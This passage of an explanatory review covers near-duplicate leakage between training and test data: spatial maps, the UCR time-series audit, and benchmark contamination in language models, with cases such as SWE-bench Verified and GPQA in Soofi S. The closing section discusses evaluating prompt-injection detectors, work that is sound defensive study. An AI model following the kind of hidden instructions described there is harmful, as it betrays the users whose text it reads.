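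On maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, this weighting had less bias than random or spatial cross-validation in all but the most strongly clustered design. In that design, the model had to extrapolate over large parts of the map, and spatial cross-validation came closest to the truth but was still biased. The exception appears to be the one of the five designs, strongly clustered with gaps, that copied the layout of Ploton's data. If so, the critics' experiment supports using spatial cross-validation for the study they had criticized.

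The latest reply tries to match the test to how the map will be used, rather than to make test points independent. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, measure how far each place on the map lies from its nearest training point. They then choose folds in which held-out points lie at similar distances from the remaining training points. The result resembles random cross-validation when the data are evenly spread and spatial cross-validation when they are clustered. In a repeat of the Amazon simulation, the method gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples. When the map covered an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, because no choice of folds can reproduce conditions that are missing from the data. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*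 (2026) uses weights for the same purpose, and also finds that a mismatch between test and use is a critical source of bias.

### Known people and new people

A similar disagreement arises over recordings of people. Keeping all of a test subject's recordings out of the training set is right for a model that will be used on new people, but a model that identifies its owner has to be trained on recordings of the owner.

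Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, applied this distinction to the UCR archive, the standard collection for classifying time series such as heartbeats, gestures and electricity use. Their rule is that the task decides which split is valid. If the task is to recognise a class in new people, no person may appear in both the training and test sets. If it is to recognise a known person, the test set needs new recordings of that person. They gave each of the 128 datasets one verdict:

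| Verdict | Datasets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 41 | The test set shares copies or a relevant source with the training set |
| Unclear | 65 | Nobody recorded the information needed to check |
| Separated | 7 | The relevant sources differ |
| Related periods | 7 | Different days or events from one continuing process |
| Generated | 8 | Artificial data, which the audit did not assess for shared sources |

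Of the 41 datasets that raise a concern, 17 have at least one test series identical to a training series. In the other 24, test and training series share a source, but there are no exact copies between them.

One set of muscle recordings fails under both parts of the rule. In one task, a model has to recognise six kinds of hand grasp, and the same five people appear in the training and test sets. In another, it has to recognise which of the five people made the movement, but each person attended only one session, so the model may recognise the session instead. Splitting by person would fix the grasp task but make the identification task impossible. Similarly, three datasets reuse blood-pressure and airway-pressure traces from a study of whether pigs were bleeding. The task is now to identify which of 52 pigs produced a trace, and the training and test pieces come from the same recordings.

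Whether a split counts as leaky can depend on the intended use, as two smartwatch datasets show. Four people made gestures on two occasions. GesturePebbleZ1 trains on the first occasion and tests on the second, while GesturePebbleZ2 trains on two people and tests on the other two. The audit flags GesturePebbleZ1 on the assumption that the watch will have new wearers. For a watch that learns its owner's gestures, the GesturePebbleZ1 split is the right one, and the other would be needlessly hard.

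Exact copies matter less than the count of 17 suggests. In nine of those datasets, fewer than 1% of the test series have a copy. Swelam and colleagues retrained MiniRocket, a fast time-series classifier, without the duplicates, and its accuracy fell on several datasets. They also scored the original model separately on the copied series and the rest. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the full score minus the score on the rest:

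| Dataset | Test series with a copy in training | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 (37%) | 100% | 99.1% | +0.3 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 (16%) | 99.2% | 72.2% | +4.4 |
| Worms | 10 of 77 (13%) | 100% | 70.1% | +3.9 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 (3%) | 36.5% | 75.2% | −1.0 |

PowerCons has by far the highest leak rate, but the copies hardly change its score because the task is so easy. The copies are probably an accident of data preparation, since a day of electricity readings is unlikely to recur exactly. In ElectricDevices, by contrast, most of the repeated series describe an appliance that was simply on or off, and two appliances can easily produce the same pattern. These repeats occur in the world. They lower the score because different appliances share them, so removing them would hide a real difficulty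 of the task.

The audit probably misses other leaks, because it searched only for identical values. In Yoga, where the task is to identify which of two actors appears in a video frame, it found no matches. Yet each training frame has a very similar frame in the test set, at a median distance of 2.1, compared with 23.8 for random pairs.

For 52 of the 128 datasets, the audit found no real prediction problem behind the labels. For example, nobody needs to know which pig produced a pressure trace. Repeats in these datasets can't be defended as realistic, because the datasets have no users whose records a random split could represent.

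### Stating the population first

Most of these disputes end once the researcher says which records the score is meant to describe. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) defines a map's accuracy this way, as a property of a stated target population of places. The same model then has a different accuracy for each population, and each calls for its own split:

| Claim | Records it is about | Suitable test |
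|---|---|---|
| This service answers its users' questions | Future questions, including repeats | Train on earlier questions, test on later ones, and keep the repeats |
| This watch recognises its owner's gestures | New occasions with a known person | Hold out whole occasions |
| This watch recognises anyone's gestures | New people | Hold out whole people |
| This map is accurate across the region | Every place on the map | Measure a random sample of places, or match the folds to the map |
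| This model can map an unsurveyed region | Places far from any measurement | Hold out whole regions |
| This model has learned the concept | Cases unlike any in training | Hold out sources and remove near-duplicates |

If future use is unknown, researchers can publish the leak rate and the accuracies on leaked and clean records. Readers can then put their own value of q into the formula. A company with a running service can estimate q by searching a sample of recent requests for near-duplicates of its training records. Until someone has estimated q this way, it is only an assumption that a random split matches real use.

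## Near-copies of test questions in language-model training data

Large language models learn from text collected across the web, which may include the questions that researchers use to test them. A benchmark's creators publish their questions, other people copy them into code repositories, forums and datasets, and developers collect all of it. The earlier formulas for the leak rate don't apply because they assume a random split, and here nobody splits the data. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't count the copies or run a 1-NN baseline.

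Training data can also contain a test question in forms that hardly resemble it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain after someone deletes the original. Even an exact copy of a question may not include its answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used a language model to sort the test questions that an exact search had found in large text collections. Of those found in a web crawl from 2025, 58% appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format and 6% with the answer in ordinary prose. The 30% that appeared without the correct answer are not near-duplicates in the sense used here.

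### Matching runs of words

Developers call the removal of test questions from training data decontamination. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the dominant method is to match n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. A typical filter works like this:

1. Put all test questions and training texts in lower case and split them into words.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words in each test question.
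3. Search the training texts for these runs.
4. Delete every training text that contains at least one.

The details vary. As Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, summarize, OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that uses runs of eight words and flags a text if more than half of it matches. Suppose that a test contains the question in the first row below, and the training data contain one of the other versions:

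| Version | 13 words | 50 characters | 8 words, over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first of May a farmer has twelve sheep and then buys three more every week. How many sheep are there after five weeks? | caught | caught | caught |
| The same, with "purchases" for "buys" | missed | caught | caught |
| A flock of twelve grows by three animals each week from 1 May. What is its size five weeks later? | missed | missed | missed |
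| 12 + 5 × 3 = 27 sheep | missed | missed | missed |

The original has 25 words, and all 13 of its 13-word sequences include "buys", so changing that one word is enough to avoid a match in the first filter. Matching shorter sequences catches more rewordings but also flags harmless text. For example, the eight-word phrase "which of the following is not an example" must occur in thousands of unrelated exams.

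Near-copies that filtering misses can still have a detectable effect on the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) added made-up passages to training data, then used the model's behaviour to infer which passages had been included. With ten exact copies of a passage, this test had an AUC of 0.90. The AUC was 0.87 when four words or word pieces were replaced in the copies, and 0.68 when about a third were replaced. A single exact copy gave 0.59.

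### Embeddings and a judging model

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposed retrieving the training texts with the most similar embeddings to each test question, then asking a strong language model whether each text is really the same question.

Spiesberger and colleagues used this method on Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They count a training text as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, is to flatten a nested list, and the matching training text is a program that does so by a different method. They searched all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the much larger pretraining data. Even so, computing the embeddings took two days on eight high-end processors.

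Using embeddings alone to find duplicates would have produced many errors. Only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. The closest training text was a duplicate for just 28% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, although 76% had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches. A 1-NN baseline that used these embeddings would therefore miss most of the duplicates.

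To check the judging model, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The model detected at least 96% of equivalent or identical tasks, but it missed 30% of the partial matches ("subsets") in CodeForces and 17% of those in MBPP. It wrongly classified at most 5.5% of the unrelated pairs as matches.

They found a duplicate for every MBPP problem and call their figures lower bounds, because the search and the judge both miss some duplicates. But false matches raise the figures, especially when many pairs are checked per problem. If a judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of pairs at random, about 76% of problems would have at least one false match among 100 pairs. A second check by a stronger model reduces this risk for CodeForces. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closely matching pairs sampled there were duplicates, far more than the judge's error rate could produce.

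Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several filters on the duplicates they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

This comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already decontaminated their data and probably removed the easiest cases. But their filtering wasn't reliable even for exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo's training sets. The developers have since fixed this.

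### Training with and without the duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. They split its 250 problems into two halves and wrote four semantic duplicates of each problem in one half. They then trained models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by the duplicates. The table shows how many points higher the models scored with the duplicates after ten passes over the data:

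| Model | Problems with duplicates in training | Problems without |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Most of the gain also appeared on problems that had no duplicate, so it seems to come from practice with this type of problem. Only the remaining 3 to 6 points can come from having seen a version of the particular problem. Comparing scores on leaked and clean test records would not reveal the effect of practice, because practice raises both.

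The experiment probably exaggerates how much this happens in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues used four duplicates of each MuSR problem per 10,000 training examples because they had found about that rate for MBPP, whose simple exercises are common in any large collection of code. They found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They also duplicated 125 problems at once, so MuSR problems made up 5% of the training examples.

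The effect also varied by benchmark. In a separate experiment on MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the copied problems but only to 48.8% on the others. Semantic duplicates raised it to 55.1% and 53.6%, respectively. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had probably learned something useful about programming. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped and sometimes lowered the score.

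Copies may matter less if they appear early in a long training run. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that adding copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data raised scores, but that the advantage faded as the models trained further on fresh data.

Translated questions can raise scores too. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four models on English data plus Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With all the translations included, every model scored higher on the English test. Mistral rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen from 55.3% to 58.1%. Some of the gain may come from additional training, since the translations also made the training set larger. Gemma started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so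 its rise to 28.4% could come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Looking for traces in the model

Researchers without access to a model's training data can only look for signs of near-copies in how the model behaves. One method checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words of a test question. This method failed on Abbas's translated MMLU questions, with an AUC below 0.5 for every model.

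Another way to detect contamination is to reword the test questions and check whether the score drops. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) objects that models also often answer a paraphrase correctly after failing the original, so some differences come from sensitivity to wording. Individual failures are therefore not good evidence of contamination. But if sensitivity to wording were the only cause, equally clear paraphrases should produce about as many gains as losses, so a large net drop would still suggest contamination.

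The clearest sign that a model was trained on test questions is that it recites ones that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. It counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, including a misspelling in one of the problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%.

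The study then marked every recited question as wrong. This lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. However, the adjustment assumes that the model could not have solved any of these questions without seeing them. The study's figures also allow a comparison of ERNIE's scores on recited and other questions:

| Benchmark | Questions recited | Score on recited questions | Score on the rest |
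|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 92% | 87% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it did not recite. Those may also have been in its training data, since a model can learn from a question without reciting it, so the true inflation is unknown. The new ranking is therefore no more reliable than the old one, although the recitation is strong evidence that test questions were in the training data.

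### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on problems reported in 12 open-source projects. A model has to change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. The original fixes are public, so a model can learn a solution without seeing the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination as reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the parameter might have been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. It was added in 4.1, according to the release notes.

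OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5 knew the official fix and could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much task-specific information the replies revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of a fix from a short hint.
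- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix when told only the task's ID.

This shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI concluded that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects this exposure, which is plausible but unproven because OpenAI did not say how many tasks were affected or how much the scores rose.

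OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases. But Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI withdrew this advice in July because about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note about evidence of memorization next to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

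### GPQA and Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model for German and English. Outsiders who examined its public training data found rephrased questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, including questions from its Diamond subset. The rephrased questions appeared in English and machine-translated German.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, confirmed this and explained the cause. They had meant to include paraphrases of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the website that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train", and their software selected data by that label. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

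The developers noticed nothing unusual during training. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and MMLU's science questions by 9.0. The 11-point rise does not measure how much the leaked questions inflated the score, because the model was improving in general and nobody retrained it without those questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) initially reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over a model with the same architecture, and that lead is equally hard to interpret.

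Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and now check each dataset against a list of approved training splits. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests. The approved list addresses the cause of the leak, but the n-gram screen could easily miss a similar one, since the leaked GPQA questions were paraphrased and partly translated.

### Datasets of harmful prompts

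Near-copies also affect the classifiers that protect language models from harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Developers usually train these classifiers on much smaller datasets, which they do split into training and test sets.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split of prompts built from shared templates. Of the test prompts, 70.1% began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The classifier also got the other 29.9% right, so the shared openings can't fully explain its accuracy. Every type of attack in the test prompts also appeared in training, which the paper gives as one reason for the random split's limits.

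*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that 10.5% of the prompts in its collection of datasets had an exact copy in another dataset. Holding out a whole dataset leaks more of these copies than cross-validation does, although the paper concludes that it eliminates some leakage that cross-validation allows. If a prompt occurs in two datasets and a researcher holds out one of them, the copy in the other always stays in the training set, whereas five-fold cross-validation would put it there only 80% of the time. Because the copied prompts are all harmless, they could make a classifier seem less prone to false alarms than it is. Avoiding this requires searching across datasets. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes a search that uses embeddings as well as 13-word runs, because two collections of attacks can rephrase the same template.
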